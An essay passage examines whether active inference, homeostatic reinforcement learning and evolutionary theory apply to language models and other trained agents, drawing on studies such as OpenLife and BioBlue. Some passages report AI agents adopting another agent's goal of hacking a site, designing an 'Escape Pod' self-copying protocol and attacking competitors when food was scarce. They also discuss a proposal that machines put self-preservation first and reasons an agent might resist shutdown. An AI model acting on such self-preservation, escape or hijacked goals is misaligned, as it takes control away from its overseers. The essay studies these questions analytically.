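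One way to judge causal knowledge is by performance, based on a theorem by Richens and Everitt that Levine explains. Suppose an experimenter changes an agent's surroundings in many small ways, tells the agent about each change, and finds that its choices always score close to the best possible. Then in almost all cases the experimenter can work out from those choices an approximately correct causal model of whatever affects the score. A thermostat would fail this test because, if someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would respond to a cold room by making it colder. The theorem covers only decisions that do not alter the surroundings, and it does not show how the agent represents causes internally. But it places no condition on how the agent learned, so passive learning would be enough if it led to such performance.

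The performance of AI agents makes a strict version of the passivity argument hard to believe. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. But developers also train these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives feedback. Pezzulo and colleagues consider such interaction essential, and it may partly explain the systems' success, so the result isn't clean evidence against them.

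Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models were never entirely passive. They count a model's outputs as the active states of its Markov blanket. A user may carry out a plan the model wrote, another program may execute the model's output, or the text may end up on a web page and later in training data. The model mostly lacks a way to perceive the results. New generations of a model then appeared about once a year, so any feedback through training was very slow. They therefore describe language models as atypical active inference agents with a gap between action and perception.

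They also use the comparison to explain why models state falsehoods fluently. If your only contact with the world were overheard conversations, and every few minutes you were switched at random to other speakers in another year, invented worlds would seem as real to you as current affairs. You might hear that a woman drew her sword and threatened heretics. She could be in a history, a fantasy novel or a video game, and you would have to keep all of these possibilities in mind to predict the next sentence.

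Kulveit and colleagues expected the gap to close in stages, as developers trained new models on web text written by earlier models, then on conversations with users, and eventually on a continuous stream of both. They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intended it.

That prediction needs a mechanism, and ordinary pretraining does not obviously provide one. Suppose a model's output makes the web more uniform, so that next year's text is easier to predict. The algorithm that trains the next model treats this text as fixed when it computes how the loss depends on the weights, so it gives the weights no credit for having helped make the text predictable. The web may therefore drift toward the models' predictions even though no model was trained to push it there. A company could create such an incentive by selecting models for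 how well they predict text they have influenced. Reinforcement learning does give credit for consequences, but the developer decides which consequences to reward, and these need not include making the world more predictable.

### Adding tools and memory

A programming agent gets feedback within seconds. It edits a file, runs the tests and reads the error message. If it predicted that the tests would pass and they fail, it can, like the lizard, either revise its view of the fault or change the code until the tests pass. Kulveit and colleagues accept web search and learning within a conversation as versions of the closed loop, but only minimal ones, because the results do not feed back into the weights. Saved notes go a little further, since a mistake that the agent records today can change what it does next week.

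Kulveit and colleagues also expect models to become more self-aware as the loop tightens. They imagine a person whose only sensory input is footage from dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help this person find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand would be very effective. Similarly, an agent that creates a file and then sees it in a folder has learned something about which parts of the computer it controls.

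Designers can also build active inference into an agent explicitly. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a conversational system with a belief about the user's hidden state and a model of how that state changes. The system evaluates candidate actions by their expected free energy, which favours actions that reduce its uncertainty about the user and lead toward its goal. The user's next message is the system's next observation.

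Agents like these fit active inference much better than a bare language model does, but their continued existence still does not depend on predicting well. Their preferences also still come from outside, usually from a user's request and from what training rewarded. Preferences can also come from other software. Levine mentions a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site.

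### Pendulums and steam engines

Critics of the principle object that it covers far too much. One of the best examples comes from Kirchhoff and colleagues, who defend it. Two pendulum clocks hang from a beam that can move a little. Each pendulum's swing shakes the beam, and in time the two swing in step. The beam meets the definition of a Markov blanket, and each pendulum's motion carries information about the other's, so each formally counts as inferring what the other is doing.

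Bruineberg and colleagues list other systems that researchers have modelled in this way, including the Earth's climate, enzyme-controlled reactions, and the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine. They conclude that the formula is too broad to distinguish living or cognitive systems from others. López-Díaz and Gershenson, citing a 2025 work by Nave, add that the formula cannot identify which systems produce their own boundaries.

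Bruineberg and colleagues also doubt that a Markov blanket marks the edge of an agent. In their example of the knee-jerk reflex, either a command from the patient's brain or a tap from the doctor's hammer can activate the nerve cells in the spine that move the leg. By definition, the blanket around a variable includes the other causes of its effects, so the blanket around the brain's command includes the hammer, which nobody considers part of the patient. They recommend distinguishing "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". Pearl blankets, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are a tool for simplifying statistical models. Friston blankets are supposed to be real boundaries in the world, and the success of the tool is not evidence that these boundaries exist.

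Language models raise the same difficulty, because the formalism does not single out one system as the agent. One could draw a Markov blanket around the network, with tokens as its sensory and active states, around the network together with its notes and tools, or around the whole data centre. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) replies that there is a continuum between treating blankets as useful fictions and treating them as real, which a sharp distinction hides. This may be right, but anyone who places a particular blanket near the real end still has to argue for it on other grounds.

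Kirchhoff and colleagues respond to the objection that the free-energy principle applies too broadly by distinguishing "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. A pendulum shows only the "mere" kind, because its present state determines what it does next. An adaptive system has a model of how the future depends on its own actions and uses that model to choose what to do. Kirchhoff and colleagues hold that only adaptive systems are autonomous.

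The distinction excludes clocks and candles, but it may not exclude a programming agent that compares two repairs before choosing one. Kirchhoff and colleagues could deny that this program qualifies, because they also connect adaptivity with keeping vital quantities within bounds, and hold that an organism without adaptivity would cease to exist. But then either planning or the precariousness that self-maintenance theorists already emphasise would distinguish agents from clocks, and one can state either requirement without mentioning free energy.

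The free-energy principle is easy to apply to trained networks because it assumes little about the systems it describes, but for the same reason it supports few conclusions about them. In particular, it gives no reason to expect a language model to protect itself. Friston argues that a system that lasts will behave as if it predicts. The reverse does not follow, because a system can predict very well, as a weather forecasting program does, without doing anything to make itself last. The file of weights does last, because technicians back it up and storage hardware corrects its errors, so it could be described as minimising free energy. But that description would fit any file maintained in this way, including one of old invoices.

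## Homeostatic drives built into artificial agents

The free-energy principle can describe almost anything that persists as if it had needs, but engineers can also deliberately build a need into a machine. They usually model it on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps internal quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar near their set points. Researchers have trained neural networks to regulate such quantities, and have put language models in situations where they face something like starvation. If the regulation works as it does in animals, some conclusions about hungry animals should also apply to these machines.

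### Reward as a fall in drive

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides what earns a reward. Nobody does this for a rat, so a theory of how rats learn also has to explain why food rewards them. It is no help to say that animals seek rewards and that rewards are whatever animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, avoid this circle by defining reward through the state of the body. Drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set point, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

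reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal's energy level has a set point of 10 and has fallen to 4. Each meal adds 3 units. The drive is the squared distance from the set point, so it starts at 36. The table compares this animal with an agent whose designer rewards it with 3 points for every meal.

| Meal | Energy level | Drive | Animal's reward | Paid agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
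| First | 4 → 7 | 36 → 9 | 27 | 3 |
| Second | 7 → 10 | 9 → 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Third | 10 → 13 | 0 → 9 | −9 | 3 |
| Fourth | 13 → 16 | 9 → 36 | −27 | 3 |

The animal does best to stop after two meals. The paid agent never has a reason to stop.

The formula also reproduces some less obvious facts about appetite. A hungry animal should avoid gambles with its food. At level 4, a guaranteed meal is worth 27, while a coin toss between no meal and a double meal is worth 0 or 36, an average of 18. Needs can also compete, so that thirst makes food less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin let the drive combine several distances, and one version that fits their conditions is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers. For an animal that is only hungry, this gives the same rewards as in the table. If the animal is also 6 units short of water, the first meal is worth about 14 instead of 27.

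Animals prepare for needs they don't have yet. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. A thermostat that responds only to present cold could not do this. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do it because reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account.

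The agent has to give later rewards less weight, however. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Adding up the rewards over an endless run gives

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive from then on

The agent cannot change its starting drive, so it earns the most reward by keeping its drive low from then on. Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximizing reward and keeping drive low coincide whenever the discount factor γ is below 1. If γ were 1, total reward would depend only on the first and last states, and an agent that nearly starved for a week before eating would earn as much as one that ate every day.

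The equation also implies that an agent at its set point loses nothing if it dies, unless the designer adds a penalty for dying. Its starting drive is zero, so its total reward can never be more than zero.

An agent must also learn what harms it without dying. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point with no knowledge and moved one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps it never got more than 40 units away, because every outward step brought a punishment and long unlucky runs are rare. But no single step could be fatal. An animal that has never met a cliff needs some other protection, such as an inherited fear of heights.

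### Wanting a limited amount

A common worry in AI safety is that an agent rewarded without limit for something will sacrifice everything else to get more of it. The agent that earns 3 points per meal would gain from owning a farm, and then a second. A homeostatic agent would not, at least if its reward depended only on its present energy level, because too much energy would be as bad for it as too little. In the essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas argues that AI safety has neglected homeostasis and would benefit from it. Pihlakas recommends giving an agent several homeostatic goals at once, so that it cannot do well by pursuing one and ignoring the others.

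Engineers can train agents to seek a limited amount of reward. Such an agent needs a record of how much it has already received, so Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, give it a running total of its past rewards, which they call its stock. They list homeostatic regulation among the uses of their method. Their agent for the video game Pong can aim for different specific scores, depending on the stock it starts with, whereas an ordinary agent would try to win by as much as possible.

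An agent with a limited appetite can still plan to gather more than it needs now. Its energy runs down, so if it thinks ahead, it will want food for tomorrow and perhaps for next year. Squirrels, for example, hoard nuts even though they can eat only so many in a day.

A limit is also easy to weaken. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus for especially tasty food. If the bonus is 10, the third meal in the table is worth 1 instead of −9, so the animal eats it. The fourth is worth −17, so the animal still stops, but above its set point.

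Designers who want a useful machine will usually add a bonus of this kind, because they also want it to do a job. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, suggests a reward of this form:

reward = task reward − λ × cost of leaving the safe range

The safe range might concern a robot's battery, its temperature or the strain on its motors, and λ sets how much the robot's condition counts. Candia-Rivera hopes this will keep success at the task from making up for severe internal damage, but the formula does not ensure it. If λ is 1, overheating subtracts 50 and completing the task adds 100, a robot that must overheat to complete the task still gains 50 by doing so.

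### Agents that share a need

An agent's drive can include another agent's needs. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested this in simulations based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. They published their first results in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended them in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

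In the simplest version, two agents each have an energy state that is either high or low. At every step, a high state has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low, and it then stays low until the agent eats. One agent, the Possessor, has all the food and chooses at each step whether to eat or to pass food to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. The run ends if either stays low for ten steps in a row, and otherwise after 2,000 steps. Yoshida and Man trained small neural networks to play the Possessor under four conditions:

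- None: the Possessor's drive depends only on its own energy.
- Cognitive empathy: the same, but the Possessor can also see the Partner's energy state.
- Affective empathy: the Possessor cannot see the Partner's state, but half of the Partner's drive counts toward its own.
- Full empathy: the Possessor sees the Partner's state and half of the Partner's drive counts.

In the first two conditions, the Possessor rarely passed food and the runs were short. In the other two, both agents usually survived for a long time. With affective empathy alone, the Possessor passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. With full empathy, it mostly waited until the Partner's energy was low.

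The Partner's death ends the run for both agents, but a selfish Possessor that is well fed has no reason to prolong the run. The equation for total reward implies that it has almost no further reward to gain. Eating always leaves the Possessor's energy high, while passing food to the Partner risks letting it drop.

In a second version, the Possessor has to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the Partner at the other end. Both agents lose 0.003 units of energy per step, and the run ends if either agent's energy gets a full unit away from the set point. An agent that starts at the set point and never eats lasts 333 steps. Yoshida and Man trained 20 Possessors in each condition. Runs with cognitive empathy lasted about 350 steps on average, so the Partner must have eaten very little. The average was 2,147 steps with affective empathy and 2,812 with full empathy.

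The Possessors in these last runs saw the Partner's energy only through an "emotional expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from the Partner's state. Each Possessor learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then used that relationship to infer the Partner's energy. This worked because the researchers gave both agents the same expression network. An AI system that tried to read people by comparison with itself would have no guarantee that their expressions relate to their internal states as its own do.

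Yoshida and Man describe the helping as emergent. The fetching and carrying did emerge, since nobody programmed the individual steps, but the researchers wrote the concern for the Partner into the drive with a weight of one half. The failure of cognitive empathy is more informative. Possessors with only cognitive empathy could see that the Partner was starving, but they let it starve because its hunger did not affect their reward.

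### A body that can fail

Yoshida and Man say that their agents have "vulnerable" bodies, meaning that an agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state. An agent finds it harder to look after itself as its condition worsens, just as a starving wolf hunts badly and so becomes hungrier. This is their response to the doubt that keeping a simulated energy level, which is only a number, near a set point has much to do with need.

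Only the third simulated world clearly fits this definition. There, two agents move around an open field, and either can have an accident that cuts its energy to −0.7. An agent below that level cannot move, so it will starve unless the other brings it food. In the two simpler worlds, a hungry Possessor can do everything a full one can until the run ends.

The idea of vulnerability comes partly from an earlier paper by Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They object that AI researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They propose that an intelligent machine should have its own goal of self-preservation, ranked above its other goals. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, illustrates the problem with a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99 per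 cent of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. Sims thinks it lacks something central to basic intelligence. The machine may still be exactly what its owner wants, if the owner needs a good dog detector and can afford to replace it.

Vulnerability may have practical advantages, though. *Need is All You Need* (2022) reports that neural networks with homeostatic features adapt to "concept shift", in which the right answers change over time.

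In software, someone still has to write the rule that disables an agent when its energy is low, and Yoshida and Man chose the threshold of −0.7. A physical robot needs no such rule, because its motors stop when the battery is flat. The designer may choose the level at which the robot starts looking for a charger, but if that level is too low, the robot will be stranded. Its set point is therefore less arbitrary than a simulated agent's.

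### Whether language models can hold a set point

Researchers can describe a quantity to a language model and ask it to keep that quantity steady, even though its training did not teach it to regulate a hunger of its own. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model received the current level and the full history of its actions and rewards, and replied with the amount to consume. Each model played every game ten times, for 100 steps each time.

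In the simplest game, the level also changed at random by between −5 and +3 at each step. Consuming earned a small reward, but for every step that the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost ten times that distance in reward. Both models mostly succeeded, adding to the level when it was low and waiting for it to fall when it was too high.

Both models did much worse with two independent quantities, although the rules for each were the same. They often did well for a while and then pushed one quantity far beyond its target of 100. In GPT-4o mini's most extreme run, the model began raising its consumption 5 units at a time, from 15 to 20, 25 and 30, and with a few interruptions reached 325 near the end. That quantity finished 10,978 units above its target. By then, the model was gaining at most a few hundred points per step for consuming and losing about 110,000 for exceeding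 the target.

In another game, the models had to build up two totals evenly, with diminishing returns on each. They tended to put everything into one total. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the first total to 1,076 and left the second at 154. A hint that balance was necessary reduced the failures but did not end them.

The failures resemble the runaway optimiser that safety researchers worry about, but they may have a more ordinary cause. One of several hypotheses from Pihlakas and Kuriakose is that the models copied the pattern of their own recent actions. This fits the extreme run well, because a network that has learned to continue text is likely to follow 15, 20, 25 and 30 with 35. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may have taught the models to treat more as better, and that developers could correct this by rewarding balance during training.

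These results are weak evidence about present models, which are far more capable than the two in the benchmark. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose which runs to describe in order to illustrate kinds of failure, and they give no overall failure rates. The language models were given their set point only as an instruction in the prompt, whereas Yoshida and Man's agents learned from many thousands of rewards for keeping their energy steady.

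Two simulations from 2026 test language models differently, by putting them under survival pressure. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents die when their energy reaches zero, and each agent always has access to its current energy level. The logs include an escalating quarrel between two agents after repeated thefts of energy. In one log, an agent's goal is to "increase energy", with no upper limit, so this behaviour is not homeostatic and may not come from a drive at all. *The Energy Society* (2026), which simulates cooperation under survival pressure, notes that language models encode a wide range of human behaviour from their training data. A model told that it is starving can imitate what starving people do in stories.

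### Six agents that had to earn their keep

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put agents under survival pressure outside a simulation, with money in place of food. They ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. Two agents used Claude, two used Gemini, and the other two used GPT and the smaller model Gemma. Software activated each agent at intervals and gave it files about its memories and identity, which it could rewrite. Every call to a model drew on a budget, and the researchers treated running out of money as death. The agents' only task was to keep going.

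The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to support itself before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers instead paid a basic income of $15 a day. No agent earned income by itself until day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by the agent sami.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. It is hard for software to earn money online because many sites require a phone number or proof that the user is human. The agents were also much better at solving problems they were given than at finding the problems they had to solve to keep running. One agent, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music over the twelve weeks. Keramati and Gutkin remark that people don't play chess on an empty stomach, and uro's composing doesn't look much like the behaviour of a hungry animal, though some of it may have been an attempt to earn money.

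The six agents' survival is no evidence that they could maintain themselves, because people helped them a great deal. People created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. A seventh agent altered the code under human supervision. Early on, the agents woke every five minutes, and sami spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep until the researchers lengthened the interval.

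The software that Masumori and colleagues started from presented the model as a personal assistant and told it, "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, they deleted this, described the agents as artificial life living in the real world, and relabelled the two sides of their transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". The agents then acted on their own initiative much more, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate what emerged from what the new description encouraged. The agents could also find out that they were part of an artificial-life project, and some discussed it.

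The budget was not a homeostatic drive in Keramati and Gutkin's sense. It had a floor but no set point, because an agent could never have too much money. Running low did not change the model's weights either, so the budget was only information to the agents. When the money ran out, the researchers paid to keep the agents running.

### What changes when a designer chooses the set point

The control structure of hunger transfers to trained networks. The equations don't depend on who chose the set point, and animals don't choose theirs either. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set point and the shape of the drive as quantities that evolution tunes. If a designer copied both into a robot that learned in the same way, the robot should also try harder when its needs are greater, avoid gambles and prepare for predictable shortages.

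Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, see an engineering advantage in agents that can learn without a reward system defined outside their bodies. The robot computes its reward inside its body, but a designer wrote the formula. Candia-Rivera concludes that such systems act without genuine concern because their objectives come from outside, and theorists who look for intrinsic norms would mostly agree. Where the objectives come from matters for whether the robot has a stake in what happens to it, but has little effect on how it acts toward someone blocking its way to the charger.

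The origin of the set point matters for predicting what an agent will want. Animals that regulated their body temperature toward 50°C would die, so we can infer roughly what an animal's body needs from its drives. A designer can choose any set point, even a harmful one, and can change it later. Biology is therefore only a rough guide to what a designed agent will want. Predicting its wants requires knowing what the designer wrote and what the agent learned from it.

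An agent with bounded needs may be safer while those needs are met but more dangerous when they aren't. In the example with the set point of 10, a meal of 3 units is worth 27 at level 4 but 45 at level 1. The agent that earns 3 points per meal values every meal the same, no matter how long it has gone without food. If people kept a homeostatic agent short of energy, it would therefore have more and more reason to take energy from them. There is some evidence of this in language models. Two of the OpenLife researchers had earlier found that language-model agents in a simulation sometimes attacked competitors when food was scarce.

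Whether a homeostatic agent would resist being switched off depends on details that the designer controls. An agent rewarded only for reducing its drives has no reason to resist once its needs are met, because it has nothing left to gain. A penalty for dying would give it a reason, and so would a task that it could finish only while running. Man and Damasio's proposal goes furthest, because a machine that put self-preservation above its other goals would have a reason to resist shutdown whatever those goals were.

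In OpenLife, the agents designed an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which an encrypted copy of an agent could move elsewhere once the others agreed that its host machine had failed. Masumori and colleagues saw no agent try to escape containment or seize resources. They do not treat this as a guarantee of safety, because people monitored the agents throughout and could stop any of them. The allowance also meant the agents never had to choose between harming someone and running out of money.

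An agent can respond only to its estimate of a need, so making people's welfare part of its drive, as Yoshida and Man did with the Partner's hunger, may not prevent conflict. Thirsty animals learn to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, and animals will work for saccharin, which contains no energy. Keramati and Gutkin explain both facts by supposing that the brain estimates the value of food and drink from taste and smell. An artificial agent would have a similar weakness. If its drive included its owner's stress, as measured by a wristband, it could lower that drive by putting the wristband on a calmer person, which would leave the owner's stress unchanged.

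## Training compared with reproduction

Evolution tuned the set points of animals, and designers choose those of robots. Gradient descent does most of the tuning in a large neural network. If gradient descent is a form of natural selection, or similar enough to it, what biologists know about the products of selection might also apply to trained networks.

Ordinary training does not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because it edits one set of weights in place. There is no population whose members vary, and nothing has offspring. The mathematics of training and natural selection is nevertheless very similar. This is easiest to see in an equation that George Price published in 1970.

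### The Price equation

Price's equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. For each type in the population, let q be its share, θ its trait value, and w its relative fitness, which is its offspring per member divided by the population average. A prime (′) marks values in the next generation.

1. A type's new share is its old share times its relative fitness: q′ = q × w.
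2. The average trait is the sum of q × θ over all types before reproduction, and the sum of q′ × θ′ afterwards.
3. The difference between these sums equals the sum of (q′ − q) × θ, which comes from changes in the types' shares, plus the sum of q′ × (θ′ − θ), which comes from changes in the trait itself.
4. By step 1, q′ − q equals q × (w − 1). This makes the first part the covariance of relative fitness with the trait, which is positive if types with high values tend to leave more offspring.

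The result is

change in average trait = covariance of w and θ + average difference between offspring and parents

Here is the calculation for two equally common types:

| Type | Trait | Fitness | Relative fitness | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The average trait rises from 2 to 7/3, an increase of 1/3. Selection accounts for the whole change because offspring have exactly the same trait value as their parents. If each offspring's value were 1/2 lower than its parent's, the second part would be −1/2, and the average would fall by 1/6 even though the fitter type was spreading.

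### Frank's law

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank uses Price's equation to connect selection with machine learning. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), he rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait times the slope of the best-fitting straight line on a plot of relative fitness against the trait. In the example, both types are 1 unit from the average, so the variance is 1. Relative fitness rises by 2/3 between trait values 1 and 3, so the slope is 1/3. Selection therefore moves the average by 1 × 1/3 = 1/3.

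Now take a single parameter of a neural network that has the value 2, and suppose that the network's score rises by 1/3 for each unit of increase. A gradient step of size 1 also moves the parameter by 1 × 1/3, to 7/3. Frank's law covers both cases:

change in parameters = metric × force + bias + noise

- The force is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters.
- The metric determines how far a given slope moves them. In a population it is the variance of the trait, or a table of variances and covariances if there are several traits. In plain gradient descent it is the step size.
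- The bias covers steady changes that the present slope does not cause. In organisms it includes any consistent difference between offspring and parents. In training it includes momentum, which carries a parameter onward in the direction of its recent changes.
- The noise is random. In training it comes mostly from the choice of examples in each batch.

Frank gets from a population to a single network by letting the types converge on their average. The slope of the fitted line then becomes the ordinary gradient at that point. A single set of parameters has no variance to serve as the metric, so an engineer has to supply a metric.

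The two processes soon diverge in the example. After one generation the variance has fallen from 1 to 8/9, and the average next moves by only 0.27. Without mutation the average can never pass 3, because no member of the population has a higher value. A gradient step does not require an existing higher value, so the network's parameter would pass 3 on the fourth step if the slope stayed at 1/3. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski et al., 2019) notes the extreme case, in which all members are identical and there is no selection.

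Newton's method, Bayesian updating and many other procedures are also special cases of Frank's law. The law is this general because it is a way of dividing a change into parts, so no experiment on bacteria or networks could refute it. Frank says plainly that it is not an empirical hypothesis.

### How exact the match can be

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a connection between a simple trial-and-error procedure and gradient descent, which calculates slopes. The trial-and-error procedure makes a small random change to a network's weights and keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises, it keeps the change with a probability that is lower for larger rises.

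Suppose each change moves a weight by 0.01 in one direction or the other, and the procedure keeps all the helpful changes and 90 per cent of the harmful ones. The average movement per trial is then 0.5 × 0.01 − 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0005 in the helpful direction. On a slope twice as steep, the procedure keeps only about 80 per cent of the harmful changes, and the average movement doubles. Whitelam and colleagues show that, for very small changes, the procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. In their simulations, the correspondence also appeared with larger changes, in both shallow and deep networks.

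The philosopher Daniel Grimmer objects that the rule for keeping harmful changes comes from statistical physics and has no basis in biology. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, also finds Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative", since it can sort the parts of an algorithm under headings without showing whether any population could evolve that way. Grimmer therefore starts from population genetics and works out when gradient methods faithfully simulate evolution. They do so on these conditions:

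- Reproduction is asexual.
- A type's fitness does not depend on how common it is.
- Members of the lineage differ only a little, and mutations are random.
- The algorithm adds noise of a particular size to each step.

The step size represents the variance of a lineage. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 means following a narrower, randomly chosen group within the lineage, and the average of that group will differ by chance from the average of the whole. This chance difference is Grimmer's version of genetic drift. If mutation adds a variance of 0.01 per generation, the noise must have a variance of 0.11, which is the 0.01 from mutation plus the 0.1 reduction in step size.

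Standard Adam, a very widely used training algorithm, comes close to simulating evolution but does not meet this test. When no change improves the score, Adam's momentum keeps carrying the weights onward, whereas a population would only drift randomly. Grimmer modifies the algorithm so that momentum can amplify an existing slope in the score but cannot move the weights without one.

At least one biological finding carries over mathematically to neural networks, because it requires only noise and a landscape, which networks also have. When mutation rates are high, populations of digital organisms come to favour types that tolerate mutations over types with the highest fitness, a result known as "survival of the flattest". Suppose a type on a narrow fitness peak has ten offspring, and half carry mutations and die. The five survivors are outnumbered by those of a type on a broad plateau that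 has eight offspring, all of which tolerate their mutations. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Grimmer, Kucharavy and colleagues, 2023) connects this with the "flat minima" of machine learning, regions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Frank describes a related effect in which noisy training spends more time in flat regions, and the networks found there tend to do better on new data.

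### What the shared form leaves out

Most conclusions about animals also depend on features of reproduction that Frank's law leaves out, and training lacks several of these features.

Some animals in a population die without reproducing, but every living animal descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. Biologists use this to explain why animals avoid being killed, compete with their own kind and help their relatives. During ordinary training, a network has no rivals or relatives, and poor performance changes its weights but does not eliminate it. Applying the conclusions about survival, rivalry and kinship to networks therefore requires some other premise. Developers sometimes add selection to training. In some methods that Frank describes, several agents learn by gradient descent at the same time, and a copy of a strong agent occasionally replaces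 a weak one. This meets Lewontin's conditions for selection, although it favours success at the developers' task.

Trial and error also takes far more computation than calculating a gradient. Finding the slope for each of a billion weights by altering them one at a time would take a billion trials, while calculus gives all the slopes in one pass back through the network. But the calculation needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, and many results that people care about, such as whether a program passes its tests, do not change smoothly. Developers then turn to reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error. For example, types A and B in the table could be two equally likely ways of tackling a programming task, one scoring 1 and the other 2, and training would make the second more common. Biologists often explain a behaviour by its past benefits, without assuming that the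 animal has foresight, and the same form of explanation works for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning makes a way of acting more common within one network, so the explanation gives no reason to expect the network to care about copies of itself.

Evolution modifies what is already there, so animals are full of historical leftovers, such as the nerve that runs from a giraffe's brain to its voice box by way of the chest. Gradient descent also moves in small steps from its current position, and Frank notes that it tends to settle at the nearest local optimum. Odd leftovers in a network would therefore not be surprising, despite the difference between training and reproduction.

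A harder problem for the comparison is that genes don't specify what an animal will do in each situation. They help to build a brain, which then learns, and what it learns is lost when the animal dies. Frank illustrates the consequences with a simplified version of a 1987 model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 bits, and only one of the roughly one million possible strings, the target, gives any advantage. Without learning, selection can't move strings gradually towards the target, because a string with 19 correct bits does no better than one with none. With learning, each individual tries random changes during its life and has more offspring if it hits the target. It still passes on the string it was born with, but individuals born with strings near the target succeed more often, so selection gradually favours those that are well placed to learn.

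Gradient descent, by contrast, stores what the network learns directly in the weights that produce its behaviour. Any conclusion that relies on evolution's indirect influence over behaviour is therefore doubtful for networks. The best-known example is the argument from contraception, which holds that evolution selected for offspring but gave people other desires. Pretraining also arguably corresponds to what an animal learns in its lifetime, and the engineers' choice of architecture, step size and training objective to evolution. On that view, the common question of whether gradient descent would instil the same drives as evolution compares processes at different levels. One exception is model-agnostic meta-learning, which improves a network's starting weights according to how well the network learns from them, then discards what it learned. This is much closer to the model with the 20 bits.

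Sexual reproduction matters mainly for conclusions about conflict inside an organism. Because it reshuffles genes, a gene usually does best by helping to build an organism that thrives when that gene is combined with many different others. Some genes, however, spread at the organism's expense. In mice, a gene cluster called the t haplotype poisons sperm that lack it, and it spreads even though it makes its carriers less fertile. Weights cannot spread this way in ordinary training, because one weight cannot leave more copies than another and the algorithm adjusts all of them to reduce the same loss. A network can therefore have something like Okasha's unity of purpose without any equivalent of fair reshuffling. The unity may be imperfect, though, because developers train a network in stages with different objectives, and tendencies from one stage may conflict with those from another.

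Sex also brings together useful mutations from different lineages. Training can do this more directly, by averaging the gradients from thousands of examples.

Drift acts through chance births and deaths, which networks don't have, but networks do start from random weights and learn from random batches. Frank points out that the variance of the batch noise is inversely proportional to batch size, so a batch a hundred times larger cuts the typical error tenfold. In a small population, a slightly harmful trait can spread by luck, so biologists have learned not to assume that every trait is useful, and the same caution is sensible with networks.

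Training provides feedback far more often than natural selection does. Selection acts on one result per lifetime, the number of offspring, which combines the effects of thousands of traits. A training algorithm adjusts the weights after every batch. If developers find that a model gives dangerous advice, they can add thousands of corrective examples and retrain it, whereas somebody breeding dogs to be less aggressive may wait many generations for suitable mutations to appear and spread. The conclusion that evolved drives lag behind a changing world depends on slow feedback, so it applies much less to a network that is still being trained. However, frequent feedback is useful only if the score measures what the developers want the network to do.

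### Speed and direction

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), by two finance researchers at MIT, presents a model that separates the speed of adaptation from its direction. Each member of a lineage takes one of two actions. In any generation, only one action succeeds, and it is the same one for every member. Only those who chose it have offspring.

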